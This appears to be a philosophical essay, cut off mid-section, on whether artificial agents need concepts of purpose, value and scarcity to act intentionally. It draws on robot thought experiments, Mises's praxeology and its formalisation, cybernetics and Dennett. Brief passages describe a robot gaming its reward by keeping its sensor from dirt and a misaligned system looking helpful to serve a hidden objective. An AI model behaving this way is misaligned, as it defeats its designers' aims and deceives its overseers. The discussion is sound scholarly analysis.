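# Whether Artificial Agents Need Concepts of Purpose, Value and Scarcity to Act Intentionally

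## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of action study the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens in it or to it. One old way of marking the difference is by purpose, so that kicking a ball counts as an action because it is done for something, while the jerk of a leg under a doctor's hammer does not. Some authors require a good deal more. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that whatever acts must also rank its ends and find its means limited, and some philosophers hold that an agent needs the concepts of such things before it can act intentionally at all. Others think that a system can act for a purpose with nothing of the kind inside it. Artificial agents are a good test of the disagreement because their makers know, or can often find out, what is inside them.

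"Purpose", "goal" and "end" all mean the same thing here: the outcome for the sake of which an agent does something.

### One robot, four designs

A cleaning robot has a battery, a charging dock and two rooms to clean. On days when the rooms are especially dirty, one charge is not enough to clean both. Engineers could build this robot in four ways, and on most days an onlooker could not tell the four versions apart.

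The *reflex robot* follows a few fixed rules, and nothing inside it represents a clean room. It keeps brushing while there is dirt under the brush, turns when there is a wall ahead, and follows the beacon to its dock when its charge falls below 20 percent.

The *trained robot* has a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation. Instead of writing the policy by hand, its makers ran the robot thousands of times and after each run adjusted the policy to favour actions that had accompanied clean floors and a charged battery. The finished robot contains only the policy, which turns sensor readings into wheel commands, and it stores no score for any option.

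The *planner* stores a target, roughly "both rooms clean, robot on dock", a map, and an estimate of how much charge each stretch of floor will use. It generates possible routes, predicts the result of each, scores the results by how close they are to the target, and drives the best route. If the stored target changes, the robot drives somewhere else.

The *reflective robot* does all this and can also think of its target as a purpose that it could drop. It can recognise that the lawnmower next door has a purpose too. It does not matter yet whether anyone has built such a machine or could build one.

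Four terms distinguish these cases. A purpose is *ascribed* when an observer uses it to describe or predict a system, whatever its inner workings, as one can with all four robots. It is *built in* when the design or training enforces it although no inner state stands for it, as in the reflex robot and, apparently, the trained one. It is *represented* when the system has an inner state that stands for the purpose and steers behaviour, as in the planner. A system *has the concept* of a purpose when it can think of something as a purpose in general, not only within one task, as only the reflective robot can.

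A thermostat can be at the bottom of this scale without being at the top. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) was willing to credit one with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He thought such descriptions were legitimate when they carry the same information about a machine as they would about a person, and useful when they help someone predict or repair the machine. But he saw no need to add that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold". He wrote that the inner structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

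A goal need not be anything mental. *Goals and targets*, a paper on how infants follow other people's actions, defines a goal as an outcome to which an action is directed. If someone swings a small child around, makes her laugh and breaks a vase, the laugh and the broken vase are both outcomes, but only the laugh is the goal. Whether the agent must also represent the outcome mentally is a separate question.

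So "must purpose be modelled?" is really several questions, and different evidence bears on each.

| Level | What the question becomes | What bears on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribed | Must an observer be able to predict the system by a purpose? | How well the description predicts behaviour, above all in new situations |
| Built in | Must design or training hold the behaviour to some outcome? | How the system came to be as it is, and whether it still reaches the outcome after a disturbance |
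| Represented | Must an inner state stand for the outcome and steer behaviour? | Finding such a state, altering it, and watching whether behaviour follows |
| Having the concept | Must the system be able to think of an outcome as a purpose? | Whether it copes with purposes in general, its own and others', in unfamiliar tasks |

Two people can agree on every fact about the reflex robot and still disagree about whether it "has a purpose", because one has the first row in mind and the other has the third.

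The same levels apply to value and scarcity. *Valuation* means ranking or scoring outcomes or actions as better or worse. *Scarcity* is the condition in which a means cannot serve all the ends it could be used for. Battery charge is scarce for all four robots as a fact about their situation. The 20 percent rule builds that limit into the reflex robot. The planner represents the limit as a number that shrinks along each imagined route. Only the reflective robot could think of charge as one scarce thing among others, such as time.

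### The vocabulary of learning machines

The robot is trained with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal.

Engineers call anything that takes in observations and picks actions an *agent*, while philosophers usually mean much more by the word. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, warns that the same word covers autonomous programs that perform tasks and, in philosophy, the capacity to act, which is tied to intention and to causation by mental states. Calling the trained robot an agent in the engineer's sense therefore leaves open whether it acts in the philosopher's sense.

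Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest treating agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A robot vacuum that learns a map of the room and starts itself up to check for dust has a low profile, but they see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent. This is a sensible way to compare machines, but it leaves open how much of the profile intentional action requires.

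A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. All four robots have one, and the trained robot has nothing else.

*Reward* is the number a learning agent receives during training as a measure of how well it is doing. The makers choose how to calculate it, for example by adding points for dirt removed and subtracting points for a dead battery. Once training ends, the robot may never receive a reward again.

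A *value function* is a stored estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. In its simplest form the value of a state *s* is

V(s) = the expected sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

where the r's are the rewards to come if the agent starts from *s* and keeps to its policy. (Many versions give later rewards less weight.) Suppose the robot is in the far room at 15 percent charge. The remaining dirt is worth 3 points, a dead battery costs 20, and staying carries an even chance of a dead battery. Staying is then worth 3 − 10 = −7. Going to the dock earns nothing now, but the robot can come back later for the 3 points, so docking is worth 3. The move with the lower immediate reward has the higher value. A robot with a value function holds estimates like these in memory; the trained robot described above docks without them, because training has already shaped its policy to do so.

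A *world model* is an inner state from which one can read what would follow from each action. The planner's map and charge estimates form one. Engineers call a training method "model-free" when it neither gives the agent such a model nor uses one to plan.

The robot's purpose can differ from its reward. If the makers reward a clean reading on the dirt sensor, a robot may learn to clean the floor or to keep the sensor away from dirt, and in a tidy test room the two habits look the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a more capable system with the wrong internal objective may still look competent and helpful, because behaving well helps it achieve that objective.

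### Whose model is it?

The designer of the reflex robot may have calculated the 20 percent figure from a model that included a floor plan, the battery's discharge curve and an estimate of the average amount of dirt. The robot itself only compares one voltage with one threshold. Saying that it "knows" it needs a fifth of its charge to get home wrongly attributes the designer's calculation to the robot.

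Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, asks whether a machine's representations belong to the robot, the designer or the observer. In one of his examples, the roboticist Rosenschein wrote a formal specification of how a machine's states should relate to the states of its surroundings, then compiled it into a circuit, so the knowledge stayed in the specification. In another, AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen, produced pictures of people standing in gardens. Viewers saw depth in the pictures, but the program followed two-dimensional constraints, such as finding enough space, and kept no photograph-like image of the drawing in progress.

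Clancey's worry also applies to the planner. Its designer decided that the world contains rooms, dirt and docks, and the words "both rooms clean" in its code are there for the engineer who reads them. If anything makes the target the planner's own representation, it is the target state's role in controlling the robot. The robot would behave the same if the label were replaced with a random string, but it would drive elsewhere if the content changed. Clancey might still have objected, since he suggested that a robot which never forms new ways of seeing its world reacts to its sensors without perceiving. That is a stronger requirement than representation in the sense used here, and it is closer to the demand for concepts.

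Conversely, a machine can contain a model that no designer put there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, by a model-free method. The researchers searched its internal activity for concepts relevant to planning, followed plans as they formed, and then intervened on those plans, which changed the agent's behaviour. The plans predicted the long-term effects of the agent's actions and helped to select them, although nobody had written a planning procedure into it. The trained robot's place among the four is therefore provisional. Its makers gave it no target and no scores, but it may have learned to represent them, and someone would have to examine its internal activity to find out.

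*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sorts existing tests for goals into behavioural tests and mechanistic tests, which look inside the agent, and finds technical and conceptual problems with both.

An observer cannot tell from a system's words alone whether it has the concept of a purpose. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled office robot. During early development, the charging dock failed with the battery at 19 percent, and the model in charge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote pages of text that included an announcement that it had achieved consciousness, notes from the robot's therapy session, and a musical about docking. The team could not reproduce this in newer models. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to pass the butter. It replied "What is my purpose?", a line from the cartoon scene that had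 inspired the benchmark, and did not do the task. A system with the concept of a purpose could produce such sentences, but so could one that was continuing a familiar script.

### A working notion of intentional action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a standard conception of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It ties acting intentionally closely to acting for a reason, and it lets one event be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar turned on the light intentionally but did not intentionally alert the burglar, although that is still something the person did. Similarly, if the planner snags a cable on its way to the dock and unplugs a lamp, what it did could be intentional under the description "driving to the dock" but not under "unplugging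 the lamp".

As a working notion, to act intentionally is to do something for a reason, or in order to bring something about, under some description. This leaves open whether action requires mental causes or represented goals. The standard theory adds to the standard conception the requirement that the right mental states cause the movement in the right way. Davidson's climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement, but he did not act. Some philosophers explain action without mental causes, and others recognise a minimal agency, in creatures as simple as bacteria, that involves no representation of goals. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, David McFarland questioned whether the study of animal behaviour needs the notions of goal-directed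 and intentional behaviour.

The definition of an intentional agent can settle the question by itself. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as one that acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, where desires are representations of a target state or rankings of such states. This definition already requires an agent to represent its purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett requires less. He defines an intentional system as anything we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For List, such predictive success is only evidence of intentional agency. The reflex robot might just meet Dennett's definition, if treating it as having goals predicted enough to be useful, but it would still need the inner states to meet List's.

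McCarthy offered a more practical test: an output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. An engineer can easily run this test on the planner by changing its target and leaving its map alone. The reflex robot has no separate target, so an engineer can rewrite its rules but can't keep them fixed and vary an intention. McCarthy anticipated this problem and held that the counterfactual has a definite meaning only within an approximate theory that treats intentions as a separate component.

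The reflective robot involves a still stronger notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in having second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have and be moved by. A robot that could consider dropping its purpose would come close to having such desires. But on Frankfurt's view, agents without them still act.

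### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

A feature is *necessary* for intentional action if nothing acts intentionally without it. It is *sufficient* if everything that has it acts intentionally. It *helps* if systems with it do better than comparable systems without it. Writers on agency conflate these claims, though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

It is easiest to show that something helps. Two robots could be run in the same rooms on the same battery, one with a charge estimate and one without. If the first finishes both rooms on nine days out of ten and the second on six, the estimate helps, but it is not necessary for finishing both rooms, because the second robot sometimes does so without it.

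A claim that a feature is sufficient for action fails if even one system has the feature and does not act. For example, a program could store a target state in a file that it never reads, so the target would have no effect on what the program does. For this reason, philosophers usually offer conditions in sets. List's account of free will has three: intentional agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and causal control over the resulting action. He takes each to be necessary and the three together to be sufficient.

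Necessity is harder to establish, because examples cannot prove it. A thousand planners with stored targets show that storing a target is one way to get the rooms clean. Ruling out every other way takes an argument that covers all possible agents, based either on the meaning of "act" or on a mathematical proof. If ranking one's ends is part of the meaning of "act", no machine could be a counterexample, and the claim may be more about the word than about machines. A mathematical proof applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions.

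A single working system without feature X refutes the claim that X is necessary, provided that the system really acts and really lacks X. The reflex robot plainly lacks a represented purpose, so someone who thinks action requires one will deny that the robot acts. The trained robot, which copes with furniture that nobody planned for, has a better claim to be acting, but after the Sokoban result the same person can reply that it may represent its purpose. More flexible behaviour strengthens the case that a machine acts, but also makes it harder to be sure that the machine doesn't represent its goal.

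## Mises's argument that action presupposes purpose, value and scarcity

Ludwig von Mises belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which starts from the choices of individuals. In *Human Action* (1949) he tried to derive the basic laws of economics from the bare fact that people act purposefully, and he called this science praxeology. He was writing about people, but if nothing can act without an end, a ranking of ends and scarce means, then any machine that acts must have them too.

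### From acting to ranking and scarcity

Mises defines action as purposeful behaviour. In the opening chapter, which circulates separately as Mises Daily's *Acting Man*, he contrasts it with reflexes and other bodily responses that a person cannot control. Action in his sense includes committing murder under a subconscious urge and sitting idle when one could have intervened, but not merely wishing that the sun would come out.

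Mises argues that a person acts only if she feels some uneasiness about the present state of affairs, imagines a better one, and expects that her behaviour can remove or at least relieve the uneasiness. A perfectly content person would have no reason to act, and someone who did not expect her behaviour to help would put up with things as they are.

Of the four cleaning robots, the planner comes closest to meeting these conditions without a concept of purpose, because it stores a target and makes predictions. The reflex robot doesn't imagine or expect anything. Whether a robot could ever feel uneasy about falling short of its target is a question about consciousness.

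Mises argues that ranking follows from choice. An actor who cannot have two things together takes one and gives up the other, which Mises describes as arranging wishes and desires into a scale. He also argues that scarcity follows from the idea of a means. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block et al., 2026) quotes his argument, from a later chapter, that nobody needs to act with regard to a thing when there is enough of it for every use. Mises's follower Murray Rothbard gave the example of air. People cannot live without it, but they do not have to economise it, so Rothbard counted it as a general condition of action rather than a means.

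In steps, the argument runs:

1. To act is to aim at an end.
2. Whoever aims at an end is uneasy about how things are, imagines something better, and expects to be able to help bring it about.
3. To act is also to choose, which means taking one thing and giving up another.
4. Whoever takes one thing over another ranks it higher.
5. Things available without limit call for no action, so whatever an actor uses as a means is scarce.
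6. Therefore every action has an end, reflects a ranking of ends, and uses scarce means.
7. Therefore every actor grasps that it has ends, that it ranks them, and that its means are scarce.

Between 6 and 7, the argument moves from what is true of every action to what every actor understands, and the premises don't support that step. Similarly, every English sentence has a grammatical structure, but a three-year-old can speak in sentences without having the concept of a noun.

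Mises does not state step 7 in this form, and his text offers evidence both for and against it. He writes that only a man who sees the world in terms of cause and effect is fit to act, which requires the actor to think in causal terms. But he also calls scales of value "nothing but an instrument for the interpretation of a man's acting", a passage quoted by Komendarczyk and colleagues. If so, the ranking belongs to whoever interprets the behaviour.

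His premises therefore have different requirements. Premise 2 requires the actor to imagine the better state, and so to represent its purpose, but the actor need not think of that state *as* a purpose. Premise 4 requires only that an observer can ascribe a ranking to the actor. Premise 5 concerns the actor's situation and could be true even if the actor had never noticed that anything was scarce.

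### What a self-defeating denial proves

Mises regarded the claim that people act purposefully as certain, because anyone who denies it is acting by doing so. In *Epistemic Scarcity*, Wright (2025) repeats the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe's version of this argument, that arguing against purposeful action is itself a purposeful act.

This argument refutes someone who says that nobody ever acts, because saying so is an action and the speaker is therefore an actor. But a claim can be impossible to deny in this way without being a necessary truth. For example, anyone who writes "nobody has ever written a sentence in English" refutes the claim by writing it, even though English might never have existed.

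The argument also doesn't support the later premises. Someone can deny that all means are scarce without contradicting herself. Her denial is an action, but unless we already accept premise 5, it doesn't show that her means are scarce.

The appeal to self-defeat is also harder to apply to machines. Suppose a language model prints "nothing acts". If printing it is an action, then at least one machine acts. A praxeologist will more likely say that the model has printed a sentence without denying anything. That may be right, but the appeal cannot establish it, because it starts with someone everybody already accepts as an actor.

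### The argument as a set of axioms

Komendarczyk and colleagues rewrote the core of praxeology in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". In this form, every assumption used in a proof must be listed as an axiom, so a proof cannot rely on the ordinary meaning of "action" or "rational".

Their language has five sorts of object: actors, actions, ends, things and times. It has six basic relations:

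- Acts(a, α, t): actor *a* performs action α at time *t*.
- Avail(a, α, t): action α is available to *a* at *t*.
- EndOf(α, E): action α has the end *E*.
- Use(α, x): action α uses the thing *x*.
- E ≻ F, for a given actor and time: the actor ranks end *E* above end *F* at that time.
- t < s: time *t* comes before time *s*.

Under axiom P3, every action has an end, and under P4, it has no more than one. Walking to work and walking for exercise count as different actions here because actions are distinguished by what they mean to the actor, not by the movements involved. Under another axiom, C1, each actor can perform at most one action at a time.

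In the axioms on preference, an actor *demonstrates* a preference for E over F when it performs an action with end E while an action with a different end F is available. Under O0, the actor's ranking contains every preference it demonstrates. Under O1, every actor performs some action at every time. Under O2, the actor ranks any two different ends that it could pursue at that time. O3 makes the ranking transitive (if E is above F and F above G, then E is above G), and O4 rules out ranking E above F and F above E at once. No axiom connects the ranking at one moment with the ranking at the next, so an actor may reverse its preferences at any time.

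Two more axioms cover scarcity. Under P6, whenever an actor uses a thing, some use of that thing is available, then or at another time, and goes unrealised. Under S1, somewhere an actor has two different available actions that use the same thing. S1 is labelled the "rationality of scarcity recognition", but the formula can be true without anyone recognising anything.

The proof that every choice has an opportunity cost shows how little these axioms assume about the actor's mind. Suppose two actions with different ends are available. The actor performs exactly one action (by O1 and C1), and that action has only one end (by P4), so at least one of the two ends goes unrealised. The actor need not have noticed the end it gave up. The result that the chosen end always ranks highest follows almost at once from O0, and the paper presents it as a check that the axioms fit together, not as a discovery.

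Other parts of Mises's theory need more than these axioms. He thought that the law of diminishing marginal utility was already implied in the idea of action. The law says that each additional unit of a good goes to a less urgent use: if Robinson Crusoe has three buckets of water for drinking, cooking and washing and loses one, he gives up the washing. To state and derive the law properly, Komendarczyk and colleagues had to add a relation that assigns units of a good to ends, and five premises:

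- Each unit goes to at most one end.
- It goes only to an end that the good can serve.
- Units of the same good are interchangeable.
- At least one good falls short of the ends it could serve.
- No unit goes to a lower end while a higher end that the good could serve remains unserved.

The paper argues that Mises built all this into the word "rational", and it presents this as a diagnosis of his reasoning, not a correction. It also identifies O2 as a hidden premise. A person's choice shows only that she preferred the chosen end to the others. It doesn't show how she ranks the ends she passed over, and no finite series of choices could show that she has a complete ranking.

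The axioms are consistent because they have a model, a structure in which every axiom is true, and contradictory axioms have none. The proof checker Lean verified the model, in which Crusoe builds a net, then a boat, and then alternates forever between deep-sea fishing and fishing from the shore. Consistency does not establish whether the axioms are true of real actors or whether real actors need anything more.

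The alternation matters because if Crusoe went deep-sea fishing at every moment once he had the boat, no use of the boat would go unrealised, and P6 would fail. Yet a man who takes his boat out at every opportunity is surely acting. A praxeologist could say that the boat has become a general condition, like air, but that is hard to believe when Crusoe had to build it. P6 looks more like a condition for having an economic problem than for acting.

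The authors mention the three prerequisites (uneasiness, the imagined better state and the expectation of success) in their introduction, but leave them out of the system because adding them would not affect any theorem. They also leave out consciousness. They intend "action" to cover only conscious, purposeful conduct, but say explicitly that this restricts how the system should be interpreted and is not an axiom. Although the ranking is a basic term of the language, they deny that this commits them to a ranking in the actor's head before and apart from the action. They treat it as an as-if description that has to agree with what the actor does.

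### A device that tosses a coin

A hypothetical wheeled device tosses a coin once a minute, then turns left on heads and right on tails. One battery powers both turns. The device has no map, target or record of past tosses. To check it against the axioms, we can assign the end *Left* to the left turn and the end *Right* to the right turn.

| Axiom | What it requires | How the device meets it |
|---|---|---|
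| T0–T6 | Times form a sequence with a first moment and no last one | Number the tosses 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| P1, P2 | Some action is always available, and actors perform only available actions | Both turns are available at every toss |
| P3 | Every action has an end | The left turn has *Left*, the right turn *Right* |
| P4 | No action has two ends | Each turn has only the one |
| P5, C1 | One action at a time | The device makes one turn per toss |
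| P6 | Using a thing leaves some use of it unrealised | The turn it does not make would have used the same battery |
| O0 | The ranking contains every demonstrated preference | On heads *Left* ranks above *Right*; on tails the reverse |
| O1 | The actor always acts | The device turns at every toss |
| O2 | The actor ranks any two available ends | There are only two, and one is always on top |
| O3 | The ranking is transitive | Two ends cannot form a chain that breaks it |
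| O4 | No end is both above and below another | Each toss gives one order |
| S1 | Two available actions use the same thing | Both turns use the battery |

The device satisfies every axiom, so every theorem is true of it. When the coin lands heads, the device demonstrates a preference for *Left*, and its opportunity cost is *Right*. If the next toss is tails, its preference has changed, which the axioms permit. Yet nothing inside the device represents an end, a ranking or a limit.

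These axioms alone therefore can't prove that an actor must represent its ends, let alone have the concept of an end. A theorem has to be true in every model of the axioms, and the device is a model in which that conclusion is false. The axioms do require an actor to have ends, rank them and use things that have other uses, but the device meets this requirement easily because whoever describes it supplies the ends and the ranking. It can even meet the extra premises for marginal utility if the battery is treated as a single unit of a good and assigned at each toss to whichever end comes up. The law is about comparisons between units, though, and here there is only one.

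The battery does not have to run down to count as scarce, because using a thing in this system means employing it, not consuming it. A pair of wheels that both turns employ would also count. The scarcity in S1 is therefore weaker than the shortage of charge that the cleaning robots faced.

The paper leaves it to the modeller to specify which options are available. If the right turn is no longer available once the coin has landed heads, P6 and S1 both fail. But if something in Crusoe's brain settles that he will build the net, then foraging is no longer available to him in the same sense. A modeller who describes Crusoe's options by what his body and tools permit should describe the device's options in the same way.

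The axioms exclude some machines. A fan that can only spin fails P6 and S1 because its motor has no alternative use. But having an alternative is a much weaker condition than having a purpose.

### The reply that the device is not an actor

A praxeologist will object that the example doesn't count, because praxeology is about actors and the device is not one. On this view, the fact that its movements fit the formulas is no more interesting than the fact that a stone can represent a point in geometry. Mises would have classed the device's turns as mechanical responses, as he did reflexes.

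This reply is fair and agrees with common sense. But if satisfying the axioms is not enough to make something an actor, some other criterion must distinguish actors from mechanisms, and that criterion will determine whether machines count as actors.

In *Human Action* (Mises Institute text), Mises says that people can understand change in only two ways, as the result of mechanical causes or as purposeful behaviour. He says we treat other people as acting because doing so works, both in daily life and in science. Instinctive behaviour in animals fits neither category well. It serves the animal's life, but Mises finds no trace of a conscious mind behind it, so he calls it quasi-action and treats "instinct" as a word for what nobody can yet explain.

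The coin-tossing device is clearly mechanical, because the coin and the motor explain everything it does. More capable machines are harder to classify. If having a mechanical explanation rules out action, then no computer acts, but neither would people if neuroscience ever explained their choices completely. Mises leaves that possibility open, since he separates mechanical from purposive explanation only as far as present knowledge requires. If something acts whenever treating it as purposeful works, then machines whose behaviour we predict best from their goals count as acting, including the planner.

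Critics of praxeology raise the same difficulty as a dilemma about the word "purposeful". If behaving purposefully means using means to reach ends, then ants act, and so do many machines. If it also requires awareness of the end, then what acts is a question for psychology, which Mises wanted to keep out of praxeology. Requiring awareness would also exclude much human conduct, since experiments suggest that goals can guide people's behaviour without their awareness, and it would be hard to reconcile with Mises's own example of the murderer. According to the economist Israel Kirzner, Mises conceded to him that we learn by observation that other beings are purposeful. If so, we cannot use praxeology to determine in advance which machines act.

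### The praxeological case against machine action

Mises wrote that the human mind cannot find out whether there are other beings, "superhuman or subhuman", who think and act in a different way. Some of his followers conclude that no machine can act as people do, but Mises did not say this.

Wright argues that AI systems are categorically unable to interpret ends, discover means or communicate subjective value through market signals. He starts from the claim that real economic action is more than picking the best item from a list. An entrepreneur often has to imagine outcomes that nobody could have listed beforehand, and revises the ends along the way. This describes someone founding a company in a new industry well, but it is far too strong as a condition on action in general. Mises counts consuming and enjoying things as action, and Crusoe invents no new end when he picks berries for supper.

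Wright's next premise is that an algorithm optimises an objective that somebody has fixed, and can only recombine what is in its data. The claim about objectives fails to distinguish training from use. Training needs a measure of success, but the trained system may pursue something else, as with the robot that learned to keep dirt away from its sensor. A language model also takes on ends that users describe to it, including ends that nobody had in mind during training. Whether a machine can produce anything new is an empirical question, but Wright holds that no improvement could help, because AI has no access to the subjective frame in which things acquire meaning. That reason comes close to restating his conclusion.

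Wright also writes that machines "can select; they cannot choose", and that they cannot have demonstrated preferences. In the formal system, an actor demonstrates a preference by performing one action while another, with a different end, is available. A machine with such alternatives would lack demonstrated preferences only if what it does is not action. Wright therefore needs to show first that machines do not act, without relying on their lack of preferences.

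Van den Hauwe (2023), in *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, relies less on praxeology. He does take from the economist Jesús Huerta de Soto the view that all human action has a creative component, and that this component requires no means at all. That sits awkwardly with Mises, for whom acting *is* using means. But his main argument comes from a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith and has two steps:

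1. A computer can run only computable models, and these adequately describe only systems whose parts interact in fixed and regular ways.
2. The human mind, together with the body and its surroundings, keeps producing new elements and new patterns of interaction, and no known mathematics can adequately model such a system.

He concludes that no computer can emulate the mind. Since entrepreneurs draw on the whole range of human abilities, no computer can replace them either.

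Digital computers run only computable procedures, and it may be that nobody can write down an adequate model of a human mind. But the conclusion follows only if a machine must contain such a model to do what entrepreneurs do. A pocket calculator does long division without modelling how a person does it. Van den Hauwe himself counts a machine as generally intelligent if it copes with the world's problems about as adequately as people do, which does not require emulating them. Nor does the limit of *known* mathematics make the impossibility of such a machine "an undeniable fact", as he calls it.

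He supports the argument with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no optimisation method beats every other on average across all possible problems. But the theorem would apply equally to human problem-solvers. People still manage to solve problems because the ones they meet are not a representative sample of all possible problems, and machines meet problems in the same world.

Some of his examples are also out of date. He describes a robot that hears "Give me the bottle", sees several bottles on the shelf and asks which one. He thinks this requires a kind of intelligence that machines will not have, but language models now commonly ask this sort of question.

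Van den Hauwe's argument about the will bears more directly on action. He says that a machine has no will, so it cannot be autonomous and therefore cannot pursue any goals. Yet in the same paper he writes that animals live to fulfil immediate goals, and that acting on a will is one of the things that set persons apart from animals. If animals can pursue goals without a human kind of will, then a machine's lack of such a will does not show that it has no goals.

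## Purpose: whether a goal must be represented to be pursued

Mises required an actor to imagine the state it aims at. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published an account of purpose that does not require this. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

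### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) studied only how an object changes its surroundings and how those changes depend on outside events that modify the object, ignoring what is inside it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition, even though somebody built it for a purpose.

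The torpedo works by negative feedback. It picks up signals from the ship and steers to reduce the error, which is the difference between its heading and the direction of the ship. If the ship turns, the error grows and the torpedo turns too. On this account the reflex robot has a purpose when it follows the beacon to its dock, although nothing inside it stands for being docked.

Slime mould is a living example. Placed in a maze with food, this single-celled organism spreads along every path, withdraws from the unsuccessful ones and settles on the shortest route. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives a control theorist's description of it, in which ρᵢ is the density of material in tube *i*:

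dρᵢ/dt = a(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + b Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The first term pulls each tube towards a set point, ρᵢ*, that depends on the nutrients nearby. The second evens out differences between connected tubes. Each tube has a set point but the route as a whole does not, so if the model is right, the mould reaches an outcome that no state inside it represents. Developmental biologists call this goal-directed behaviour. Hallgren writes that many cognitive scientists would refuse to call the mould an agent, partly because it has no mental representation of a goal.

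### Seeking what does not exist

The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in 1950 that the cybernetic definition excluded almost nothing, since any movement ends in some relation to something and an observer may interpret that relation as the movement's goal. A falling stone, for instance, reliably ends up on the ground. He also pointed out that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

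His most lasting objection is that people can look for things that do not exist. Applied to an alchemist, it runs like this:

1. An alchemist can search for the philosopher's stone, although there is no such stone.
2. Something that does not exist sends out no signals, and nobody can end up in a spatial relation to it.
3. So neither signals from the stone nor a final relation to it can make this a search for the stone.
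4. Searching for the stone is different from searching for the fountain of youth, although neither exists.
5. So the difference must come from the searcher, and the obvious candidate is a representation, because one can represent what is not there.

Steps 1 to 4 are hard to deny, and they refute the idea that a goal is an object at the other end of a feedback loop. Step 5 is weaker. A male moth flying through a wood with no females is still looking for one. We can explain this by the history of its species, in which the flight pattern evolved because it led to mates, so the purpose is built in. Similarly, the reflex robot keeps looking for dirt on a spotless floor.

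A history of selection or training cannot explain every search, though. An alchemist can decide to look for something that nobody has ever looked for, and neither selection nor training has fitted the alchemist's movements to that object. So Taylor's case gives a good reason to think that an agent must represent the purposes it takes up without any history of pursuing them, but it does not show that an agent must represent every purpose.

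The feedback theorist can also locate the goal inside the machine. A car's cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour keeps the throttle open on a hill where the car can only reach 90. The goal state never occurs, but a stored number controls the throttle, and changing that number changes what the car does. This reply preserves the feedback account by adding a simple represented goal.

Taylor's own account, which is close to Mises's, required the agent to desire something in the future and to believe that its behaviour would help bring it about. Rosenblueth and Wiener stood by their approach in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), arguing that methods for studying people and animals are fruitful only if they also apply to machines.

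The 2013 paper *Machine wanting* argues that every goal-directed system gets its direction from outside the thing that moves: a smaller entity moves within a larger field, which pulls it back when it strays. A bacterium in a spreading cloud of sugar fits this description well. For human wants, the paper proposes a field inside the brain. It also argues that wants are physical things, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. That may be true of logic on paper, but a running computer is also physical, and the paper accepts that a standard computer might be able to simulate such a field.

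### Predicting a system by its goals

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways an observer can predict a chess program's moves: from the physics of its circuits, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and asking what a sensible player would do next. He called the third the *intentional stance*. For most people it is the only practical way to play against the program, and Dennett held that its success is what justifies talk of the program's goals.

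The standard objection is that almost any behaviour fits some goal. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett discussed this example himself and answered that describing the lectern this way doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from knowing that lecterns are heavy.

The objection also has a more precise, mathematical version. For any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, we can define a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. The system then maximises its utility perfectly. But this "goal" is just a list of the system's behaviour. A useful goal is much shorter than the list and still predicts most of it. Hallgren therefore treats the intentional stance as a form of compression, which trades the complexity of a description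 against its accuracy.

### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* options, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log p(action)] − log(1/n)

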